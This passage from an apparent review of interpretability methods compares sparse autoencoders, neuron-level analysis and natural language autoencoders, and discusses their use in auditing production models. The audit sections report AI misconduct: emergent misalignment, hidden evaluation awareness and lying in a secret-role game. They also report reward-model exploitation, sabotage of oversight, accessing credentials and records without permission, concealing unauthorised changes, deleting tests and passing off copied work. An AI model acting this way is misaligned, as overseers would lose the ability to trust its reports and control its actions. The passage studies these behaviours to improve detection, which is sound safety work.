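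Labels and a successful intervention don't guarantee that a dense direction is one the model uses. The same three researchers had demonstrated this in an earlier paper. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied subspace patching, which replaces an activation's component along a direction with the component from another prompt. If v has length 1, patching from activation a into activation x gives

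x + (v · a − v · x)v

Their smallest example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as twice the second value plus the third, so the output always equals x. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second could have an effect but is always zero, so the output depends only on the third.

The direction halfway between the first two is v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. Patching along v from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch uses the difference in the first value between the prompts to switch on the second value, which the network never otherwise uses. This makes v look as though it carries the input.

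A transformer's MLP can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 Small, 3,072 neurons feed into 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. In the task with Mary and John, Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find a direction in layer 8's MLP that seemed to encode the order of the names. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, patching reduced the preference by only 13.5%. Patching the entire MLP activation did not reduce it.

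A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the preference on average, and by 127.5% with the corresponding part removed. Subspace patching can therefore find a genuine direction, but its effect on the output isn't enough to show that the direction is genuine.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition, and they attribute the practical examples to choices in training and evaluation. The small network supports part of the objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden values makes the supposedly false direction the one that carries the signal. They consider this reading less plausible in a transformer, where the rotation would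 have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream.

Methods that search for an effect on the output are the most likely to find a direction that affects the output but that the model doesn't normally use. The two kinds of prompt don't differ along such a direction, so the difference of their means has no component along it. ReFT-r1 learns from the output, so the fact that it steers better than the difference of means isn't evidence that its direction is closer to the one the model normally uses.

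### Real features can lose

Even a dictionary of true features could score worse than the baselines on most of these benchmarks. Suppose a judgement of harmful intent depends on the sum of 100 independent, equally important features with perpendicular directions. The best single feature then explains 1% of the variation in that sum, and the best 20 explain 20%. A dense probe can add the 100 directions together and compute the whole sum with one dot product. Smith and colleagues say that something like this could explain their results, but so could a failure of the SAEs to learn the right features. Prompting can also steer better than SAEs without identifying any direction, because developers train chat models to follow instructions.

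Korznikov and colleagues found that dictionaries with random decoder directions did nearly as well at probing as trained ones, so outperforming dense vectors or supervised methods at probing would not prove that a dictionary's features are real.

When sparse features do worse than another method, the result is more informative if it shows why. Probes performed worse on reconstructed activations than on the original ones, which showed that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent. The "living room" feature did not activate on French text, which showed that its label was too broad, but the feature may still be a real part of how the model represents the English phrase.

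## Feature explanations in audits of production models

A developer auditing a model has questions that benchmarks don't cover, such as why its behaviour changed during training or whether it acts differently when it appears to be in a test. The published audits are case reports. A good one shows that a particular feature helped to explain a particular behaviour and that the explanation held up when tested, but it cannot show how often the method misses problems. If a developer describes five cases of misconduct that features revealed, the same features may have missed none or five hundred others. Most of these reports also come from the company that built the model, and researchers publish unsuccessful searches less often. An exception is Smith and colleagues' report that sparse features were worse than dense probes at detecting harmful intent.

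### The "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that spreads far beyond the narrow task a model was fine-tuned on. For example, a version of GPT-4o trained to give bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer.

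The researchers ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to draw out misaligned answers, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment. The strongest ranked tenth by rise in activation and another ranked 573rd, so ranking by activation alone would have picked different features. In ordinary text, the strongest feature fired on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also fired on jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona, and the researchers named it "toxic persona".

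Adding the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The group limited the strength of each edit so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, which makes general damage to the output an unlikely explanation. Models fine-tuned on correct answers in the same fields stayed aligned, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the misalignment. The rise in this feature's activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. That result is partly circular, since the group had ranked the features using nine of the misaligned models, but they report that a single misaligned model is enough to identify the most relevant features.

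The toxic persona is only part of the explanation. Most of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, and they had different effects. The toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, which the "sarcasm/satire" feature could cause. No single feature produced the same mix of bad behaviours as any of the fine-tuned models.

Wang and colleagues also propose using the feature as an early warning. When they varied the share of bad examples in the training data, the feature's activation rose substantially at 5%, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score became measurable only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The rise at 5% could be a warning of misbehaviour that the tests missed, or a false alarm about a model that behaves well. Another result favours the first reading, because the feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on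 coding tasks, which scored zero on the main misalignment test but showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on others.

The conditions suited the method because the researchers already knew what behaviour they were trying to explain, and a brief, narrow fine-tuning run had probably made it one of the largest changes inside the model. When they ranked features using only the training data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. An auditor who did not know about the misalignment would have had to read through those 100 features and recognise the relevant ones.

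Researchers outside the company have since found similar features. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open-weight models before and after misalignment training. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation strengthened, while features for safety and the assistant's identity weakened. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models almost back to their original rates.

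### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

As Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model stated more and more often that it was being tested. If it behaves well partly because it recognizes that it is being tested, safety tests will overstate how well it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model, a report on its evaluations, describes an attempt to measure this effect.

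The company trained an SAE on a middle layer and compared an early snapshot of the model with the final one. On tests of misaligned behaviour, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activation had risen most. These top-ten lists also included features for punctuation in structured data and for sexual roleplay, so the researchers still had to judge which entries mattered. They selected four features: "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". They added six more SAE features, such as one for living in a simulation, and four dense vectors from pairs of contrasting prompts. They then subtracted each vector separately, at every token.

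| Test | Unedited model says it is a test | Misaligned actions, unedited | Misaligned actions after subtraction | Claude Sonnet 4, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios offering a chance to misbehave | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | |

On the invented scenarios, all 14 vectors reduced how often the model mentioned being tested, but many had little or no effect on misconduct. Subtracting ten random SAE features of the same length produced no misaligned actions, which rules out the explanation that any strong intervention causes misconduct. The vectors could still mix the idea of a test with the idea of behaving ethically, but Anthropic considers this less likely because neither the features' top examples nor the contrasting prompts refer to good or bad behaviour.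 Subtraction can also make the model more inclined to treat the scenario as real, rather than only removing any sign that it is artificial.

The features explained little of the model's ordinary behaviour. Anthropic collected 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot, which misbehaved more often, and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the features predicted which responses were misaligned only slightly better than chance.

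Dense vectors worked about as well as features once the researchers knew what to look for. In longer simulated conversations, the "fake or suspicious content" feature and a dense vector contrasting a fictional scenario with a real one stood out for increasing several kinds of concerning behaviour. The SAE was more useful for suggesting concepts than for testing them, although the model's own statements had already raised the suspicion. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) likewise combines linear probes with SAE features, using the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Its probe results suggest that models may recognise many prompts in existing deception tests as evaluations.

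### Features and emotion vectors in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a feature whose effect one would not predict from its label. An early version of the model lacked the credentials to finish a coding task and looked for them where it had no permission to search. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. When the researchers subtracted the feature's direction and reran the episode, the model tried to finish the task by ordinary means. Adding the direction also reduced the searching, because the model refused the task as unsafe. This happened at edit strengths well below those that made the output incoherent.

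In other scenarios, a moderate amount of such a feature increased misconduct and a larger amount reduced it. Anthropic interprets these features as representing both the forbidden action and a negative judgement of it. An auditor who sees one of them active therefore cannot tell whether it makes the action more or less likely.

The same audit used emotion vectors, which are dense vectors that Anthropic builds by contrasting the model's activations on stories whose characters feel different emotions. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the reason to look for them is that training pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits, so models may develop internal machinery that emulates emotions. The vectors show how a model represents emotion concepts, but not whether it feels anything.

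The researchers cut off real coding sessions just before the model did something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and had it continue from there while steering it. Vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. The reported effects are differences between adding and subtracting the same vector, so any damage common to both edits cancels out. In sessions without steering, positive emotion vectors were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless ones.

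Negative emotion vectors do not always go with better behaviour. In another test, representations of desperation grew stronger as the model repeatedly failed a task, then weakened once it cheated. Anthropic also found that the effects of features often changed during training, which made it difficult to explain a change in behaviour by a change in how active a feature was.

### Features labelled "deception"

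A feature labelled "deception" would be very useful to auditors if it fired whenever a model deceived someone. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested such features with a game in which the model has a secret role and will probably lose if it admits to that role. All 38 models they tried lied at least once.

The researchers used Gemma Scope to check which features were active during the lies. Features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies, as were two for political falsehoods and misinformation. Only a feature for secrecy was reliably active. The deception features were also inactive on selected examples from an earlier study of a model that concealed insider trading. On Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers steered with more than 100 features whose labels related to deception. The model continued to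 lie even at the lowest and highest settings. Steering with a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool was working.

One likely reason is that the labels come from text about deception. A model that lies about which team it is on writes the same sentence as a model telling the truth, and the sentence doesn't mention lying. Another possible reason is redundancy between features. The evidence is also limited to between 2 and 30 games per model, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call it preliminary.

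Their second experiment seems more favourable to SAEs. Using 149 prompts about insider trading, they compared feature activity in responses that made the trade and responses that refused. Plots of all the features together, without labels, showed separate clusters. But the features that differed most included ones for quantity fields, securities regulation, financial transactions and trade-execution code. These differences may only reflect whether a response contained a trade.

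A dictionary can preserve information about deception that no single label reveals. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared classifiers that used SAE features from one layer of Gemma 2 27B with classifiers that used the original activations. The features did not clearly improve deception detection overall, but they seemed to preserve the signal, and some classifiers did better with them in one setting.

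Anthropic has reported cases in which feature labels did match the model's behavior. When an early version of Claude Mythos Preview removed the traces of a change it had no permission to make, features for strategic manipulation and for concealed or deceptive actions were active. The company also monitored training by flagging transcripts on which a feature was unusually active. It then had to discard groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction about it, so these features also respond to deception as a topic. The published examples come from transcripts that a feature or some other check had already singled out, so they cannot be used to estimate how many deceptive transcripts the features missed.

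### When no feature fires

Auditors sometimes also treat the fact that a feature is inactive as evidence. In one episode, Anthropic had told Claude Mythos Preview not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. The model wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer and used it without disclosing this. Features for cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared, but no concerning feature was active while the model wrote the search. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model made the search too broad by accident.

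Another episode in the same audit shows why that inference is weak. The model deleted a test file after being told not to modify any tests. A tool for describing activations in words produced descriptions that mentioned grading on about 10% of the tokens, although the model never mentioned it. The researchers found an SAE feature for self-aware rule-breaking but none for grading. They were inclined to trust the descriptions and suspected that their dictionary was too small to have learned a grading feature. The SAE probably missed a representation of grading, but this is uncertain because the descriptions can include invented details. The lack of relevant feature activity during the database search could have been a similar miss. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had changed during training, but cautioned that this did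 not rule out strategic deception.

Researchers can count what an audit misses only if they know what it should have found. In a 2025 auditing game that met this condition, teams tried to find an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. Wang and colleagues describe their audit as relatively straightforward because they did not have to discover the problem first.

Anthropic's later audits depend less on SAE features. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes running trained probes on every transcript during most of the later stages of training. A probe for "feeling bored" unexpectedly flagged a transcript in which the model had copied a reference solution and presented it as its own work. To examine flagged transcripts, Anthropic mainly used natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a short written description. The *System Card* (2026)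 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, bases its analysis of the model's internals on the same tool.

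## Explaining models by neurons or by prose

Recent work has moved away from sparse dictionaries in two directions. Anthropic uses written descriptions, while other work returns to the model's own neurons, which most of the field had given up on because each one mixed too many concepts to interpret. An SAE puts a second network, with its own errors and absorbed features, between the researcher and the model. Using one is hard to justify if neurons or written descriptions explain the model just as well.

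### The original evidence for superposition

The Inception v1 neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars was for years the standard example of polysemanticity, and the leading explanation was superposition. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata helped find one of the founding examples in 2019, a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. The researchers took this to mean that the network stored "car" in a combination of neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the same shape.

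Inception v1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture and says weak interpretability tools made the problem look worse. With newer architectural improvements, and the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small networks covered broad concepts, such as many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, the small networks should have packed unrelated concepts together. Broad SAE features similarly split into more specific ones in larger dictionaries.

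Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect related patterns during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find two unrelated patterns. Cammarata has followed neurons through training and found this process in every case examined. Those observations matter because a chain of small steps can connect almost any two concepts after the fact. But an observer who knows a neuron's history still can't tell from its firing which of the patterns is present.

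In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3 32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. The percentages depend on what counts as one job and how far down the range of activations one looks. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its firings seemed unrelated to ships until Cammarata noticed that the next word was often "boat". The labelling tool had missed this pattern because it used only the preceding text.

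### What a modern neuron computes

The poles come from the design of the MLPs in many current models, where each neuron multiplies two readings of the incoming activation x:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here g and u are the neuron's two input vectors, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to the ReLU. The neuron adds aw to the residual stream, where w is a fixed output vector. If g · x is 4 and u · x is 2, a is about 7.9. If g · x is still 4 but u · x is −2, a is about −7.9, and the neuron adds the opposite vector. If g · x is −4, the first factor is close to zero, so the neuron adds very little whether u · x is 2 or −2.

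A neuron's positive and negative values can therefore serve different purposes, so each counts as a separate pole. Counting poles makes neurons look cleaner, since a neuron with one purpose on each side counts as two clean poles. The comparison with SAEs is still fair because an SAE feature has only a positive side.

Because its output vector is fixed, a neuron can also have the same effect in contexts that look unrelated. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description, based on the text that activates it, doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get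 a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers selected neurons without extra training and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, just as SAE features did worse than dense probes. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did.

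### Measurements on Qwen3.6

The most detailed measurements come from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on every forward pass raised the loss by 2.9%. If the loss were 2.0, this rise would lower the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 6%. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons directly with SAEs, found MLP neurons to be an equally sparse basis, and then used neurons to trace circuits.

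A neuron can have several roles even when representations are sparse, so Tigges and colleagues examined what neurons do in circuits. For each firing, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected. They then grouped firings with similar connections into "modes". A neuron that fires on river banks and on savings banks would have one mode if its connections were similar in both contexts, and two if they differed. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

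To describe the neurons in words, the group used AI agents that ran experiments on each one. They tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to predict the neuron's value token by token where it was strongly active. These predictions recovered 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron.
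- From the descriptions, a model wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is an easy comparison, as it is for feature labels. Even a description as broad as "US states" would probably pass the detection test for the Colorado neuron. The second test is harder and more useful because it measures the effect on the model's predictions. But its score is a percentage of what the best possible simulation could recover, not of the full increase in loss. If ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and the best possible simulation could undo 0.08 of that, a score of 73% would mean undoing about 0.058, or 58% of the full increase.

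Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that how many depends on what counts as a single concept. Their descriptions also fit strong firings better than weak ones. They defend the focus on strong firings by pointing out that neurons have most of their influence when their values are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

### Other texts and other models

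These results cover more of a model on some texts than on others. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want interpretability most for behaviour that nobody expected, so results on familiar text may not help in those cases. The post suggests testing on jailbreaks, nonsense, glitch tokens, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

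A small average rise in loss can come from large failures on rare text. In the example with a loss of 2.0, the average would rise by 0.058 if the loss rose by 5.8 on 1% of tokens and stayed the same on the rest. On that 1%, the probability of the correct answer would fall by a factor of about 330.

The results also come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each had to keep per token while allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. That is about 4,600 neurons in each of the largest model's 62 layers, while SAEs typically use tens or hundreds of features. The two figures allow for different amounts of damage, but a list of 4,600 neurons is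 too long to serve as a short explanation. The number of neurons also grew with model size in the other three families of dense models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

The figure for Qwen3.6 also leaves out a shared expert that processes every token. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and left the shared expert untouched. With the shared expert included, inneratom-ai puts the share of neurons kept at about 18%. This implies that the shared expert has roughly 500 neurons per layer, more than the 320 kept elsewhere. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share to 12%.

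Some of the apparent cleanness may come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective partly because each expert received similar tokens. When a simple clustering algorithm grouped the tokens instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has run this check on Qwen3.6, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

### What would settle the dispute

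Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the need for compression is much greater in the residual stream and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, the neurons could be readable even though the residual stream holds more concepts than dimensions. Most SAEs describe the residual stream, so they might still be needed there.

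The strongest evidence for superposition in neurons would be a concept that later neurons detect from a combination of unrelated earlier neurons. Researchers could test a candidate by changing the combination while keeping each neuron's overall activity as similar as possible, then checking whether later neurons respond as predicted. A few confirmed cases in ordinary language models would contradict Cammarata's account. If wide searches found none, superposition in neurons would become much less plausible.

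Varying the size of a language model while keeping its training text fixed would also help distinguish between the two views. Superposition predicts that neurons in smaller models will mix more unrelated concepts, while Cammarata predicts that they will represent broader ones. The test needs a reliable way to decide which concepts are related, because people and language models can both invent connections. One control would be to mix the activating passages of two different neurons and ask the same labellers whether they appear to come from a single neuron with one main job. If the labellers often said yes, the estimate of 90% would mean little. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of that estimate.

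### Splitting the weights

Neurons and SAE features need not match the steps of a network's computation, and activation statistics alone cannot reveal those steps. Suppose two concepts are each present or absent, so an activation is (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). One network uses the two entries separately. Another feeds them into a single neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is positive only when both concepts are present. The activations are the same in both networks, so an SAE trained on them will learn the same dictionary, even though the second network uses only the combination.

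The difference is in the weights. Parameter decomposition therefore splits the weights instead of the activations, writing a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction v and writes one direction u. The pieces are trained to add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on any one input. In the example, the first network needs pieces that read (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the second needs only one that reads (1, 1).

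Linsefors notes that one such method, VPD, found fewer active pieces in a model's MLPs than there were neurons. If the MLPs computed many more functions than they have neurons, we would expect VPD to find more pieces, although it may have missed some or merged them.

Weights can also be misleading. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still treat neurons as polysemantic and study the links between more interpretable components. All these links pass through the residual stream, where directions overlap, so two unrelated components can have a strong link by accident. Some strongly linked components never interact on real text. Identifying the links that matter therefore requires information about the inputs as well as the weights.

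### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations in ordinary English instead of with a dictionary of features. Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build an NLA from two copies of the model they are studying. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word's starting vector and writes a few short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only this text and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation.

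The reconstructor and the verbalizer learn from the same error, ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a smaller error. The verbalizer's output must stay under 500 tokens, and the training activations come from longer texts, so it cannot copy the model's entire input.

The reconstruction error doesn't measure whether the text is readable. In early runs without special preparation, the text sometimes became garbled even as reconstruction improved. The group therefore first trains both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. Claude is told to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point, which may build Claude's assumptions into the descriptions. A penalty then discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from this style. Explained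 variance is about 0.3 to 0.4 after the preparation and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

The method takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, and describing each activation then takes about 500 tokens. Running it on every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens, so auditors have to choose which tokens to examine.

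### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions referred to the eventual language well before the model wrote anything in it. In one, they mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched for them.

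In another case, they gave the model a calculation whose answer was 491 and rigged its tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and used that instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph based on SAE features helped to test this hypothesis and supported it, showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool ran.

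The audit also found signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. The group described 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. The group flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the method, gives the rate as 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% on real user traffic.

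Checking 50 tokens per transcript makes false alarms more likely, since an error on one token in 1,000 would flag about 5% of transcripts if errors were independent. In a comparison set of 50 internal coding transcripts, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations. The method can also miss clear cases. On a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model's output identified the scenario as a test more often than the descriptions did. Even descriptions of tokens next to these statements in the output did not mention a test.

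Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the 2025 auditing game, in which a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku has a hidden tendency to exploit known faults in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. AI agents with an NLA could identify this tendency without access to the training data. An SAE trained on the same general text did not reliably help. It had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

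This result is less clear as evidence that the NLA reads activations accurately. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the hidden tendency, and some of the description may have come from those weights rather than from the activation. An auditor would still find the description useful. The result also depended on the layer, since NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention reward models.

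### Text that identifies without explaining

On five tests with known answers, the descriptions became more informative as training continued, although some gains were small. For Opus 4.6, accuracy on a classification test rose from 83% to 86%. A model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five, so these scores are not evidence that an NLA adds anything.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses questions that are harder to answer from the text, such as a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. Qwen3 8B received either the text or descriptions of four to eight of its own activations. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, it answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text.

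A verbalizer could still work by guessing the nearby text and rewriting it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this with three versions of one base model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word without saying it. All three processed the same text, but the same verbalizer gave a different answer for each, so it must have used information from the activations.

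Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successfully reconstructing an activation from a description shows only that the description is enough to identify the activation, not that the description is true. Suppose a model has just two activations, one for questions and one for statements. The verbalizer could write "a text about Korea" for every question and "a text about France" for every statement. The reconstructor would learn this code and rebuild both activations perfectly, even though neither description was true.

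Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and changing their order. This hardly harmed reconstruction, so the information was not mainly in the exact wording. But the code in the example would also survive translation. Deleting individual claims gives better evidence, since reconstruction was harmed more by the loss of true claims than false ones. However, the difference was noisy, and the descriptions contained false claims at a substantial rate that did not fall during training.

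The false claims were usually related to the text. A description of a passage about Korean history might get the dynasty right but name a source that the passage never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. These findings cover only claims about the input, which researchers can check against the original text, unlike claims about the model's reasoning.

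Interventions can test some of those claims. In one experiment, a system prompt rewarded Claude Opus 4.6 for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered with a random vector. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so this is better evidence than an earlier test in which changing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed a rhyme about half the time. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

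Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state affected the model's choice, but question whether that state was a belief about rewards. It could instead have represented the instructions or a tendency towards a particular answer. They make the same objection to the evidence on test awareness. Steering the model and making the prompts more realistic changed the descriptions as expected, but a state that represented only how artificial a prompt looked could have changed in the same way.
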